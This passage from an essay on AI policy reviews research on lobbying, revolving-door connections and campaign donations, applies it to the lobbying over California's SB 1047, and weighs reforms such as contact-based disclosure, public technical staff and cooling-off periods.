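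### What connections and donations buy

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying a change that the lobbyists did not choose. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) examined what happened to the income of former congressional staff who had become lobbyists when the politician they used to work for left Congress. The lobbyists no longer had a former boss in office, but their skill and knowledge of procedure stayed the same.

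Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months and lasted. It was largest when the politician had sat on a powerful committee dealing with taxes or spending, and too small to detect otherwise. The study compared these lobbyists with others tied to politicians of the same party and chamber who stayed in office, so a general swing against one party can't explain the result.

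Clients were therefore paying for the connection as well as for expertise. The study measured lobbyists' revenue, not legislation, so it doesn't show whether clients got anything for the connection. They could have been overpaying, though they would presumably notice eventually. The result helps explain why a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers to lobby against SB 1047. If connections to governors work like connections to senators, the adviser's value as a lobbyist will fall when Newsom leaves office.

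*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by the political scientists Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives to request meetings with local CREDO members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called the attendees "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

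| Who the office offered | Email said "constituents" | Email said "donors" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior policymaker, including those two | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they were much more likely to get one with somebody important. The emails were randomly assigned to offices, so shared opinions can't explain the difference. The emails didn't say that the donors had given to that particular politician, so someone who writes large cheques to a politician in person probably gets better treatment.

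The percentages are based on small numbers: a member or chief of staff was available in eight of the 64 offices that heard about donors and in three of the other 127. Still, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred tries. But the experiment covered only one group, one bill and one party's members. It also provides little evidence about votes. Nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two sets of offices, which is too few to reveal any effect.

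This makes it more plausible that donations to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall gave technology investors easier access to him. The same goes for donors who favour AI safety laws. Access lets donors make their case, and a politician who hears one side's arguments more often may come to believe them without trading a vote for money.

### Whose preferences become law

The most famous study in this field, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), covers policy more broadly. The political scientists Gilens and Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy issues with what average citizens, the affluent and organised interest groups had wanted. They found that wealthy people and business groups had substantial influence of their own, while average citizens had little or none. In a later reply to critics, published on the Election Law Blog, they restated the result, writing that people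 with less money had "essentially no influence" on government decisions.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected that the data could not support such a strong conclusion about cause and effect. Rich and average Americans agree about most things, and when the government adopts a policy both groups want, nobody can tell which group influenced the decision. If they agreed on 900 issues out of 1,000, only the other 100 could show which group had more influence, and a few survey errors could change the answer. Bashir argued that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average Americans, and that when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often.

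Gilens and Page also seem to contradict Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that money predicted very little. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that both could be right, because the positions of a few established groups affect what Congress does, while the total spending on each side mostly cancels out. For example, an official may care what the largest company in an industry thinks, almost regardless of how much it paid its lobbyists.

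Anthropic's letter did more to change SB 1047's text than Google's much larger lobbying budget. Critics who want to know which companies influence AI policy should look at whose letters officials answer as well as who spends the most.

### Disclosure rules

Reformers usually propose disclosure first. Disclosure helps researchers: Kang's study and the one by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues both relied on reports that lobbyists had to file under a 1995 federal law. It is less clear whether disclosure restrains companies. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that making officials disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly, while another considered the federal disclosure law a success.

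Disclosure also misses people who avoid the legal definition of a lobbyist. Federal law counts someone as a lobbyist only if they spend at least 20% of their time lobbying, so a former official who makes three calls a month to influential contacts need not register. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) found that lobbying firms' revenue rose when they hired former congressional officials who did not register.

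A rule based on contacts would work better than one based on time. California could require companies to report the date, office and bill for every contact, and to file these reports within days during August and September. Such a record would have shown whether a16z's adviser contacted Newsom's office about SB 1047, though not what the adviser said or whether it changed Newsom's mind.

In 2007 Congress tightened its rules on lobbying disclosure and the revolving door. Companies that lobbied more, relative to their assets, had larger share price losses around the time the law passed, according to *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby*. This suggests that shareholders expected lobbying to become less profitable. They may have been wrong, and a fall in share prices doesn't show that later laws served the public better.

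### Public technical staff

Legislatures could also hire more people who understand AI. Hertel-Fernandez's work on copied bills supports this indirectly, though it found only a correlation between having few resources and copying bills.

During the fight over SB 1047, an engineer working for the Assembly could quickly have corrected a16z's mistake about the fine-tuning threshold and Wiener's mistake about when the state could sue. Ten such specialists at $250,000 each, a hypothetical but generous figure, would cost $2.5 million a year, less than Google spent lobbying California in 2025.

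More technical expertise in government will not always lead to stricter laws. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with technical staff are sometimes less likely to support the most extreme regulation, which may be an improvement if the extreme version is unworkable. Outside organisations, including companies, also fund some technical positions in government. An engineer funded by a company may give excellent advice and still be slow to suggest a rule that would hurt that company.

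### Cooling-off periods and conflict rules

A cooling-off period stops former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for a set time. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues' results suggest that a short one will mostly delay the problem, because a lobbyist's connection to a politician keeps its value while the politician stays in office. If a senator serves another ten years, a former aide barred from lobbying for one year can still profit from the connection for the other nine. A ban that lasted until the senator left would cover the whole period in which the connection is valuable, but it would also discourage some capable people from working for the government.

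Enforcement has been weak too. An analysis reported by the Miami Herald flagged three former members of Congress whose filings indicated that they or their teams had lobbied their old chamber too soon. Russ Feingold, a former senator who helped write the 2007 restrictions, said that without enforcement the law "doesn't mean much". He wanted congressional officials to check the filings and refer possible violations to prosecutors, which would cost very little.

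Conflict-of-interest rules have even less direct evidence behind them. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that government ethics offices review AI jobs less rigorously than jobs in older industries because they don't know what different roles at AI companies involve. Birhane and colleagues recommend borrowing from the fight against tobacco companies by setting binding rules on how officials deal with industry and protecting research from industry money. They acknowledge that campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often fallen short.

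Any such disclosure rule should cover advocacy groups and their donors as well as companies. It would then have required both Fei-Fei Li and Dan Hendrycks to declare their business interests whenever they advised legislators on SB 1047, and readers would not have had to learn about those interests from opponents. A simple measure for campaign donors, suggested by the experiment on congressional offices, is to forbid people from mentioning donations when they ask for a meeting. That would have removed the only difference between the experiment's two emails, but it would not affect a donor whom the politician already knows.
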